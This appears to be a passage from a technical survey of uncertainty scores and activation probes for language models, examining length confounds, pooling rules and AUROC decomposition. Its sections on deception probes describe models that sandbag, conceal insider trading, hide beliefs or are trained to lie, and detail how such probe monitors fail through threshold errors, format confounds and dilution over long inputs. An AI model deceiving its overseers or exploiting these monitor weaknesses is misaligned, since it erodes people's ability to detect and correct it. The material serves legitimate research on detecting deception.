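*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) reports this second kind. It measures a model's confidence at the first meaningful token of a short answer, using the entropy at that position. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation between this confidence and answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, and shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 with correctness held fixed. On TriviaQA, it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18 for Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 for Mistral.

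The PopQA result is reassuring because, if signal and length are unrelated among answers of equal correctness, length cannot be why the signal predicts correctness. The TriviaQA result is ambiguous by itself, because both useful and useless signals can still have a correlation of −0.18 with length.

The uncorrected figures are more informative. If a signal predicted correctness only through a linear link with length, its correlation with correctness could be no stronger than its correlation with length. For Mistral on TriviaQA, that limit is 0.25. The signal's AUROC there was 0.727, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 if the scores are roughly normal, so length could explain some of its performance but not all of it.

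Partial correlation, like a fitted line, misses curved relationships. It also gives a correlation, which an operator can't readily translate into missed errors and false alarms.

### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues developed the most detailed version of residualising. Their method, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, starts by fitting a straight line to the uncertainty scores u of a set of training responses with lengths L:

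û = αL + β.

The corrected score for each new response is u − û, its score minus the score the line predicts for its length. If a 50-token translation has a summed surprisal of 8 and the line predicts 5, its corrected score is 3. This step needs no correctness labels.

When quality really changes with length, full subtraction would remove useful information. The researchers therefore fit a second line, q̂ = δL + γ, to the quality of labelled training responses and use u − û − q̂ as the corrected score. If quality falls with length, δ is negative, so subtracting q̂ makes the corrected uncertainty rise with length.

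They used simple subtraction for translation and the second version for summarisation (XSum) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They measured success by the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows the ratio before and after correction for Llama 3.1 8B. The translation figures are averages over eight datasets, with quality measured by the Comet metric.

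| Score | Translation | Summarisation | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed surprisal | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.38 |
| Mean entropy | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Word differences between sampled answers | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.36 → 0.36 |

The correction clearly helps with translation. The largest gain was for summed surprisal on Finnish-to-English, from 0.19 to 0.47. For summarisation, the correction does almost nothing with this model and slightly more with Gemma 2 9B, where the three token-based scores gained 0.02 to 0.03. The score that compares sampled answers barely changes, as expected, because it depends less on length.

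Some of the biggest gains only make up for a poor starting score. With MetricX, another measure of translation quality, the correction nearly doubles the average result for summed surprisal, from 0.20 to 0.39, but this is still below the 0.45 that mean entropy reaches without correction.

The case for simple subtraction in translation is that quality hardly changes with length. This is a fair approximation for summed surprisal, because its slopes for Llama ranged from 0.33 to 0.52 after rescaling, while most of the quality slopes were below 0.1 in size. It is less convincing for mean surprisal, whose slopes were only −0.01 to −0.09. Of the 24 quality slopes for Llama, 14 were statistically significant. In one German-to-English dataset, quality fell with length nearly four times as steeply as mean surprisal did, so a good uncertainty score should rise with length there, but subtraction removes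 the trend.

Mean entropy's gains on GSM8K may have come from removing a distortion or from adding length to the score. Accuracy fell with length on these problems, so adding the quality trend back builds a predictor of errors into the score. A length-only baseline would help separate the two explanations, but the results do not include one.

The second formula also depends on units. Multiplying every uncertainty score by ten leaves the ranking of those scores unchanged but makes the quality trend count for a tenth as much in the corrected score. Anyone who uses the formula has to put uncertainty and quality on a common scale first and report how they did so.

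### What a straight line leaves behind

**Curvature.** As Score A showed, correcting with a straight line can leave a curved relationship with length that still predicts errors. Quadratic and cubic fits can follow such a curve, but Vashurin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from them. For Llama's translations, a quadratic raised the average result for summed surprisal from 0.46 to 0.49 but lowered that for mean entropy from 0.55 to 0.48. Since a quadratic always fits its training data at least as well as a line, the drop suggests that it fit new responses poorly, perhaps at lengths with few examples, or that it removed useful variation.

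Subtracting a line fitted to score against length adjusts for the average score at each length but not for the spread. Means of token-level signals vary more across short responses, so short responses still receive most of the extreme scores. Dividing each residual by the typical spread at its length would help if there are enough responses to estimate that spread.

**Lost signal.** When wrong responses are longer, a line fitted to all responses absorbs part of the difference between right and wrong, as happened with Score B. Fitting the line only to right responses avoids this. Score B has no length trend among right responses, so its AUROC would stay at 0.76. This fix needs correctness labels, and it assumes the trend for right responses also holds for wrong ones.

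A length correction fitted to one dataset can be wrong for another, even in direction. For Llama, the score that compares sampled answers rose with length on GSM8K math problems (a slope of 0.22) but fell with length on Russian-to-English translation (−0.15). A correction fitted to those translations would adjust the GSM8K scores in the wrong direction.

The choice of length correction can also change whether a signal appears to work. Subtracting the length trend brought the AUROC of Althoubi's count of hedging expressions below chance, but dividing the same count by length left it at 0.61.

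### Several checks on the same answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, applied several of these checks to models that answer questions about images. Their test measures whether a score can separate questions about badly degraded photographs from questions about clear ones, whereas the other tests here measure whether a score can identify wrong answers. The photographs come from VizWiz, a collection taken by blind people.

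The researchers controlled for length in two ways. They compared only answers with the same number of words, and subtracted a length trend fitted to the answers about clear photographs. They kept the lower of the two AUROCs. The table gives results for four of the nine models. The controlled column shows the best of four scores that compare sampled answers, one of which is semantic entropy.

| Model | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best score, length controlled | Refusals, degraded / clear |
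|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 71% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 46% / 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 63% / 3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 8% / 1% |

For the first three models, word count is a better predictor than semantic entropy, and little of the uncertainty signal remains after the length controls. Adding an uncertainty score to a length-only classifier changed the AUROC by only +0.01 for Gemma and −0.01 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For InternVL, length has no predictive value, and the uncertainty scores work well. The problem also depends on the kind of question. For invalid or subjective questions about clear photographs, the best score kept an AUROC of at least 0.72 for all nine models after controlling for length.

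Refusals probably explain most of the difference between models. Gemma, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite often decline to answer when a photograph is unreadable, and a refusal tends to differ in length from an ordinary answer. Since a refusal expresses uncertainty, controlling for length may remove some of what the scores correctly detect. The controlled results measure only how well the scores find degraded photographs that can't already be identified from the answer's length.

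The value of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is sensitive to how length is controlled. It rises to 0.66 if the control uses the length of the full answer, and to 0.73 if it includes only lengths shared by at least five answers of each kind. Wang and colleagues cut every answer to at most 20 tokens before scoring, and 95% of this model's answers about degraded photographs reached that limit. Among answers that all have 20 tokens, the word count mostly reflects how many tokens each word splits into, so it is partly a measure of vocabulary.

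### Changing the length

Changing the length directly, as Braun and colleagues did with counting, avoids having to model how length and the score are related, but it is hard to change the length without changing anything else.

Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase" to the questions and recomputed every score for four models. For Gemma's answers about degraded photographs, length had outperformed the best uncertainty score, 0.87 to 0.77. With the new instruction, length did worse, 0.82 to 0.88. Whether length beats uncertainty can therefore depend on one sentence in the prompt.

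Besides changing the length of answers, the instruction reduced refusals on degraded photographs from 27–71% across the four models to 11–43%. The uncertainty score may have improved because answers became more uniform in length, because fewer of them were refusals, or because short answers are easier to compare with each other. On questions that the photograph could not settle, such as those that might refer to several objects, the instruction lowered the best score by 0.06 to 0.07 for all four models.

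Adding text to a finished answer gives tighter control, but it can change the label as well as the score, as happened in Janiak and colleagues' repetition test. The added text is also unlike anything the model would have written. This kind of test shows how a pooling rule reacts to extra tokens, but changing the prompt comes closer to showing how a monitor would behave when an operator asks for shorter answers.

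## Pooling and length in honesty and deception probes

Researchers train deception probes on texts labelled honest or deceptive, so they choose a pooling rule both when they fit the probe and when they apply it. These rules can differ. For example, researchers may fit a probe on the last token of each training text and then use it to score every token of a new response.

With a linear probe, a mismatch in pooling between fitting and scoring is easy to overlook because averaging the raw token scores gives the same number as scoring the averaged activations: (1/L) Σ (w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b, where h̄ is the mean activation. But the weights w depend on what the researchers averaged before fitting.

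Suppose activations contain two independent features, and both are 1 higher in deceptive responses. The first is constant within a response and varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1. The second varies only from token to token, with a standard deviation of 3. The best weight for each feature is its difference divided by its variance. For single tokens that gives weights of 1 and 0.11, so the probe relies mostly on the first feature. Averaging 100 tokens cuts the second feature's variance from 9 to 0.09, so its weight rises to 11 and the probe relies mostly on that one. If the features are normally distributed, the AUROCs are:

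| Probe fitted on | Applied to one token | Applied to a mean of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Means of 100 tokens | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Both probes use the same two features and labels. The probe fitted on means is nearly perfect on means but poor on single tokens, while averaging hardly helps the other.

### Apollo Research's probes

Much of the work on deception probes builds on Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The researchers tested linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it deceived, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the main probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

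Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-implemented this probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their training texts combine instructions to be honest or deceptive with statements of fact. They cut the last five words from each statement and train the probe on only the last five tokens of what remains, but they score a new response by averaging the probe's output over all the tokens of the model's message except its reasoning.

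Apollo Research lists cases in which averaging led to the wrong classification even though the individual token scores looked reasonable. This could happen if a long, mostly accurate message diluted the score of a single lie. The probe also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception.

The 1% false-alarm rate was set on unrelated chat, where the probe scored far lower than on other responses. The researchers suggest that the probe may partly detect text about deception, so the same threshold could flag many honest responses in situations that involve deception. A second probe, trained on role-playing scenarios, separated honest from deceptive responses well but did not separate deceptive responses from control responses. Such a probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless for monitoring ordinary traffic.

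Pooling affects the threshold too. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores across all chat responses, although the monitor judges each response by its mean score. When they set the threshold on response means instead, the share of deceptive role-playing responses caught fell from 96% to 73.2%, but the AUROCs were unaffected.

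The direction of the change is surprising because token scores vary more than means do, so a threshold based on tokens would normally be higher and catch fewer responses. One possible explanation is that some short chat responses had high means. Suppose 98 chat responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 0.3, and two have five tokens each and means of 0.6 and 0.7. The two short responses supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, so the 99th percentile of token scores is below 0.3. A threshold there flags 2% of responses. Flagging only 1% requires a threshold above 0.6, which would miss a deceptive response with a mean of 0.5.

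### One template, two opposite effects

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained probes on role-playing responses and tested them on sandbagging responses from Apollo Research's data. In all five models, the probes tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagging ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. The role-playing data consist of free dialogue, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers with reasoning and markup tags. Averaging over the whole response might have made the probes sensitive to that difference in format.

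To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging response with the same sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer the original response had selected, and kept the original label. After preliminary tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researcher chose to compare averaging over the whole response with averaging over only its last four tokens. The researcher then ran the procedure without further changes on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used to design it.

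The researcher fitted a separate logistic-regression probe for each pooling rule on 287 role-playing examples, using activations from a little over a quarter of the way through the network. Each probe then scored both versions of the same 912 responses.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

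The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Someone who averaged whole responses would conclude that the template removed most of the reversal, while someone who used the last four tokens would conclude that it created one. Neither probe works on the templated responses, since both AUROCs are below 0.5.

The researcher later found that the code had treated some training responses as new messages instead of continuations of messages already begun. Correcting this barely changed the results. After the correction, the template raised the AUROC from 0.218 to 0.419 for whole responses and lowered it from 0.570 to 0.376 for the last four tokens, a difference of 0.395 between the two changes.

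The experiment does not establish why the template has these effects, because the template shortens the response, removes the reasoning, changes the wording and puts the answer near the end all at once. In preliminary tests, removing only the markup tags did not improve the whole-response results, so the tags alone are an unlikely cause. The last four tokens of a templated response are the end of the answer and perhaps a few fixed words, so most of the differences between responses at these tokens must come from the answer or from the question and instructions before it.

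The result may not hold for other models either. The final test used a second Llama model, and in the preliminary tests on Gemma the template barely changed the whole-response AUROC.

Another problem is that most of the deceptive responses answer questions from WMDP, a set about dangerous knowledge, while most of the honest ones answer questions from MMLU, a set of general exam questions. A score based only on which set a question came from has an AUROC of 0.946, far above that of either probe. The opposite effects of the template also appeared within each set, which suggests that the source of the question does not fully explain them. But this check is weak because only 21 deceptive responses answered MMLU questions and only 29 honest ones answered WMDP questions.

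### When refitting causes the difference

In the template experiment, each pooling rule had its own probe, which scored both versions of a response. Refitting therefore cannot explain the change within either row, but it could explain part of the difference between the rows. The interval of 0.350 to 0.448 does not account for variation from refitting, because the researcher calculated it with both probes held fixed.

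Refitting alone can have an even larger effect, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) found with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell the ally the truth and the rival the opposite. Jayabahu fitted probes to detect the true bit on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals. The probes always read the activations at the last token before the answer, so no pooling was involved.

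The test used 14 versions of the system prompt with the same Llama-3.1-8B weights. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted on a separate reference prompt and kept fixed, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across the same versions. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although neither made any errors on held-out conversations with allies. A researcher who looked only at the refitted probes might have concluded that the prompt had reversed how the model represents the truth.

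A fuller version of the template experiment would score responses with each of its two probes under both pooling rules. This would show whether the template's effect depends on the rule used for scoring, regardless of the probe, which would make pooling at test time the cause, or on the probe, which would make fitting the cause.

### Why maximum pooling wins in one study and loses in another

Two recent studies seem to disagree about how well taking a maximum over tokens works. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, found that taking the maximum beat averaging in all 12 combinations of three models and four question-answering datasets. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that it did worse than reading the last token in all six of their combinations.

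| | Fujikawa and Sato | Sadeghi and Becker |
|---|---|---|
| What the probe detects | hallucinated answers | true answers, positive reviews |
| How they fitted it | with the maximum in place | on the last token of each text |
| What they take the maximum of | each of 256 learned features | one score per token |
| AUROC of the maximum | 0.015 to 0.021 above the mean, averaged for each model | 0.043 to 0.101 below the last token |

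The choice of comparison does not explain the disagreement. Sadeghi and Becker also tried averaging, which beat the maximum in all six cases. For truthfulness in Gemma-3-12B, the last token had an AUROC of 0.969, the mean was 0.013 lower and the maximum was 0.101 lower.

Max pooling and averaging differed mainly in how the direction was fitted. For max pooling, Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction from the activations at the last token and then applied it to every token. Suppose this direction gives about +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones at the last token, but +3 at a comma in the middle of either kind of answer. Every answer with a comma then has a maximum of 3, so the score no longer separates true from false. The fitting did nothing to prevent this because the commas were never training examples. For averaging, the researchers computed a new direction from averaged activations,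 so fitting and scoring matched. They did not fit a direction on all token positions, and they state that their result does not show that such a direction would do worse.

In Fujikawa and Sato's detector, a small network turns the activations at each token into 256 features. The detector takes the highest value of each feature across the response and combines those values into a score. Because training includes this maximum, a feature that is high on harmless tokens causes errors that training corrects. The highest values of different features can come from different tokens, so the detector can combine evidence from several parts of the response.

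Averaging also weakens the training signal when evidence is rare. If a feature is active on only 5% of a response's tokens, and about equally active on each, averaging gives it at most a twentieth of the signal that taking the maximum would.

Even when the two pooling rules match, performance also depends on where in the network pooling happens. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations and trained the rest of the network on the result, max pooling scored below mean pooling in 9 of the 12 cases. For Llama-3.3-70B on TriviaQA, max pooling had an AUROC of 0.880 on raw activations and 0.937 when the network transformed each token first, while mean pooling scored about 0.91 either way. Taking the maximum of each raw activation separately mixes values from different tokens before the network can learn which combinations matter.

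A maximum tends to rise with length, so its advantage could come from detecting long answers. Fujikawa and Sato checked this on encyclopaedic answers with a median length of about 740 tokens, where length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.59. For the smaller of two Llama models, the maximum reached 0.783 and the mean 0.759. For the larger model, both reached 0.739. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked names, dates and other details lacked support. Using a percentage keeps long answers from being labelled as hallucinated merely because they have more room for an error.

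That is good evidence that length does not explain the results on long answers, but it does not cover short answers, where the maximum had its most consistent advantage. Length predicted errors on similar short questions in Janiak and colleagues' study, so the short-answer results need their own length-only baseline.

### Averaging a contrast pair divides by length

Some probes use a contrast pair, two copies of the same claim with different endings. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, add "Is this claim true? Yes" to one copy and "Is this claim true? No" to the other. The probe takes the difference between the two sets of activations as input.

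In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The two copies are identical up to the final word, so their activations are too, and they cancel when one copy is subtracted from the other. If each copy has L tokens, the difference between the averages is

h̄(Yes) − h̄(No) = (h(Yes) − h(No)) / L,

where the right-hand side uses only the final token. Averaging therefore adds no information from the rest of the claim. It takes the last-token difference and divides it by the length of the text.

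Gorbett and colleagues confirmed this on 5,030 short factual statements. The averaged and last-token differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99999). The ratio of their sizes matched the number of tokens to within 0.002 on average.

Dividing by the number of tokens can reverse the order of two scores. If the last-token difference gives a score of 3 for a 30-token claim and 2 for a 10-token claim, averaging turns these into 0.1 and 0.2. Thresholds also stop transferring between datasets. The median text had 17 to 20 tokens in the set of short statements but about 195 in a set of film reviews, so averaging makes the same last-token difference about ten times smaller in the reviews.

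In practice, averaging reduced performance modestly. Switching from averages to the last token raised the AUROC by 0.022 for a probe based on the difference between class means and left it unchanged for logistic regression. The study's main measure, how often probes on two different models both classify the same false claim as true, fell from 11.0% to 9.1% for the difference-of-means probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% for logistic regression. The improvements were largest on one of the datasets with longer claims, and none of the study's conclusions changed.

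The cancellation depends on where the two texts differ. Apollo Research's training pairs have different instructions at the start, so the activations at every later token can differ, and averaging them combines information from many tokens.

### Probes on very long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts. These probes do not detect deception, but the same pooling problem affects them in an extreme form, because a harmful request may be a tiny part of a very long prompt.

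If each token of a 20-token harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1, the mean score falls from 0.2 in a 100-token prompt to −0.99 in a 10,000-token prompt, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Attention probes can reduce this dilution by giving some tokens more weight, but Kramár and colleagues found that their softmax weights make them fire too often on long inputs. This is likely because one harmless token can take nearly all the weight and determine the score. As with max pooling, a longer prompt is more likely to contain such a token. These tokens are rare in short prompts, so a probe trained on short prompts has little opportunity to learn to ignore them.

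MultiMax gives each token several learned scores, takes the maximum of each score over the prompt and adds the maxima. It generalised better to long inputs than averaging did, but this improvement depends on ordinary tokens rarely getting high scores.

The MultiMax researchers often deliberately use different pooling rules for fitting and scoring. They sometimes train with softmax weights and then score with the maximum. One older method they compare it with trains a probe on averages, then computes a moving average along the prompt and keeps its highest value. They accept the mismatch because training on long prompts would cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

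A mismatch is therefore not always harmful. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a direction fitted on averages and scored by the maximum, and it never beat the last token. But their texts were short answers and reviews of at most 120 words, where averaging dilutes the signal only a little and taking the maximum can't help much. In a prompt of many thousands of tokens, avoiding dilution may matter more than using the rule the probe was trained for.

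### Controlling for length and instructions

Lies and honest answers often differ in length because the prompts that produce them do. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested whether this difference in length explained the results of a score called residual rank. The score measures how much of the variation in a text's activations lies outside its eight strongest directions. It tends to rise with the number of tokens and is always zero for a text of eight tokens or fewer.

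Nyoma asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 20 geographical facts, once directly and once with instructions to give a false answer as part of a role-play. The role-play prompts were longer, so Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the direct questions until the lengths matched. This padding raised the average score of the honest answers from 0.160 to 0.179, while the lies averaged 0.238. Every lie scored higher than every honest answer both before and after padding (AUROC 1.000).

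By these figures, about a quarter of the original gap came from length. The rest may not all be due to deception. Repeated filler adds little variety to the activations, so it probably raises the score less than the same number of ordinary words would. The test is also so small that even 20 successes out of 20 are statistically compatible with a true success rate of 83%. And padding does not remove the role-play, which appears only in the prompts for lies. A stronger comparison would use role-play prompts of the same length that ask the model to tell the truth.

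The same problem affects a linear probe from the same study. Nyoma trained it on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two, and every AUROC was 1.000. But all the lies came from one role-play template and all the honest answers from short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as Nyoma points out. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, as one would expect if differences in wording were enough to separate the two groups.

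A probe can also learn to recognise instructions when its training texts are all the same length. In Cooney and colleagues' version of the Apollo Research probe, the training tokens come from statements with the last five words removed. "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" would become "The city", which is neither true nor false. The label still depends on whether the instruction was to be honest or deceptive, so the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. It might instead detect an intention to deceive, and there is no way to tell which from the training data.

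One useful control is to give a model both honest and deceptive instructions and have it write something that asserts nothing, such as a greeting or a repetition of the question. If the probe still separates the two groups, its score on real lies could come largely from the instructions, and it might miss a model that deceives without being told to.

### Reading one answer token

Researchers can avoid pooling by asking the model a follow-up question and reading the activations at its one-word answer. Apollo Research tried this by adding "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" after each response. The resulting probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

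Cooney and colleagues ask the model "Did you lie in the last message?", and their Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no" answer. For training, they asked models which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Honest models and lying models that deny it both answer "no", so the probe has to use more than the word itself to tell them apart.

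They compared this probe with the one that averages over the response in two tests. The first used models prompted to lie. The second used 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses labeled honest, so 0.5 is chance.

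| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On trained lies, the two probes ranked responses about equally well, but the averaging probe's classifications were close to chance. The researchers had set both thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The Did-You-Lie probe's advantage on trained lies therefore seems to come mainly from a threshold that transfers better to other kinds of text.

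The Did-You-Lie probe had a clearer advantage when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide what it knew about the user's gender. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the averaging probe. The two probes also had different training data, so this does not show that reading one token is better than averaging. To isolate the effect of pooling, researchers would have to train both probes on the same data.

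A score read at a fixed position can still depend on length, because the activations at the answer token can carry information about the length of the response before it. Adding neutral sentences to a response before asking the question would show how much length affects the score.

The method also introduces a choice of how to word the question. Across about 30 models, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.82 for "did you lie" and 0.79 for two questions about honesty and truthfulness. The difference was larger for some individual models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, asking whether the response was honest lowered accuracy from 0.87 to 0.73, while for Gemma-2-9B, asking whether the answer was truthful raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79.

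When no follow-up question is asked, a probe that reads only one position can miss evidence elsewhere in a long response. On the long answers in Fujikawa and Sato's study, three probes that read a fixed position had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.65, while four detectors that combined evidence from many tokens had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. On the much shorter answers that Sadeghi and Becker used to test truthfulness, using the last token worked slightly better than averaging over tokens.

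Using a fixed position also doesn't establish what a probe measures. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the model's required answer are the same in every conversation with an ally, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either. In conversations with a rival, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals then had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit, while one fitted only on conversations with allies averaged 0.006 on the same activations. The first probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the bit, it may have detected only a stored copy. Even so, the information was still there, so the second probe's AUROC far below 0.5 was no evidence that the model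 had lost it.

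## Comparing answers within a question and across questions

Most studies compute a single AUROC over responses to hundreds of different questions. AUROC compares every right response with every wrong one, and in nearly all of these pairs the two responses answer different questions. A score can therefore get a high AUROC just by separating hard questions from easy ones.

### Splitting AUROC into two parts

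Suppose a model gives R(q) right responses and W(q) wrong ones to question q. Across all questions there are ΣR(q) × ΣW(q) pairs of one right and one wrong response, and Σ R(q)W(q) of them come from the same question. Call the same-question share λ. The combined figure is then a weighted average over the two kinds of pair:

combined AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

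If every question has the same number of responses, λ is at most one divided by the number of questions, or 0.5% on a benchmark of 200 questions. Sampling more responses per question doesn't raise this limit, because it adds pairs both within and across questions.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) draws two consequences from this identity. First, a score that depends only on the question is the same for every response to that question, so every same-question pair is a tie and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Second, a study with only one response per question has no same-question pairs, so researchers can't measure the within-question part and can only test whether the signal adds anything to a question-only baseline.

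Zhou and colleagues give a small example using certainty scores, where a higher score should mean a right answer. A model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. Every answer to the easy question scores 1, and every answer to the hard question scores 0.

| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 18 | 9 (all ties) | 0.50 |
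| Different questions | 82 | 81 | 0.99 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The score identifies the easy question almost perfectly, but it is no help in choosing among the ten answers to either question.

### Good calibration doesn't help

A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) point out that calibration also doesn't measure whether scores separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and on a large benchmark with equally many easy and hard questions, their AUROC is about 0.95. Yet all answers to the same question have the same score.

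Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by sampling 30 responses per question from nine models on four reasoning benchmarks. They measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. They also weighted a vote among the answers by confidence, and counted how many fewer responses this vote needed than a plain majority vote to reach the same accuracy.

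| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Right answer scores higher | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" in a 0-or-1 rating | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for choosing answers, while the within-question measure correctly ranked all four scores by how useful they were for this. The published formula for that measure gives no credit for ties, which would penalise the 0-or-1 rating most because it ties so often. But that rating also saved the fewest responses, so the formula probably doesn't explain why it ranked last.

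### How much certainty reveals about the question

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the identity for five reasoning models on three benchmarks. Two were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest, and the third was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They scored each response by the mean certainty of its tokens. On average, 99.05% of pairs were between responses to different questions. The table shows average AUROCs over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

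| Certainty measure | Same question | Different questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Self-certainty | 0.584 | 0.799 | 0.797 |
| Negative entropy | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.707 |
| Highest log probability | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.697 |

The logit gap is the difference in log probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable. Self-certainty is the average negative log probability of the top twenty tokens. It is high when the model gives nearly all the probability to one or two of them.

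The combined AUROC is almost identical to the AUROC for answers to different questions, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how well a signal separates answers to the same question. Entropy has a combined AUROC of 0.707 but is close to chance within a question. On one model, Gemma 4 26B, the logit gap has a combined AUROC of 0.763 but a same-question AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance.

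Some of the difference comes from very easy and very hard questions. If a model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, that question has no same-question pairs but still appears in different-question pairs, which are then especially easy to rank. This was true of about a third of the 1,290 combinations of model and question.

Zhou and colleagues checked this by ranking whole questions. For pairs of questions that a model answered with different accuracy, they computed the probability that the easier one had the higher average certainty. For the logit gap, this was 0.740 over all questions but 0.666 over those with both right and wrong responses. The within-question AUROC was 0.615, slightly higher than in the table because this version weights each question equally instead of each pair. The difference of 0.051 between 0.666 and 0.615 could be due to chance (95% interval −0.007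 to 0.112). For entropy and the highest log probability, a clear difference remained.

Within-question AUROC excludes a model's most persistent errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, there is no right answer to compare it with, so the question doesn't affect the score. A signal could detect all of these errors or none of them and still have the same within-question AUROC.

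### Where in the response the information sits

Averaging the logit gap over only part of each response separates the two kinds of information.

| Tokens averaged | Ranking questions by difficulty | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Whole response | 0.740 | 0.615 |

Signals from the first 1,000 tokens rank questions nearly as well as signals from the whole response, but they contain no usable information about which response to a given question will be right, which appears later. One likely reason is that responses to the same question start similarly and diverge only once the model has committed to an approach.

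Some of the late signal comes from tokens outside the final answer. After Zhou and colleagues removed the final answer from the last 1,000 tokens, the within-question AUROC was 0.628. The pattern also varies between models. For Gemma 4 26B, the AUROC was lower for the last 1,000 tokens (0.533) than for the whole response (0.568).

### A probe that detects the problem

Probes on a model's activations can have the same weakness, and a test with one response per question would not reveal it. Bulut first measured the AUROC that problem difficulty alone can produce. Using 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses to 91,573 mathematics problems, Bulut scored each response by the share of the *other* responses to the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other response.

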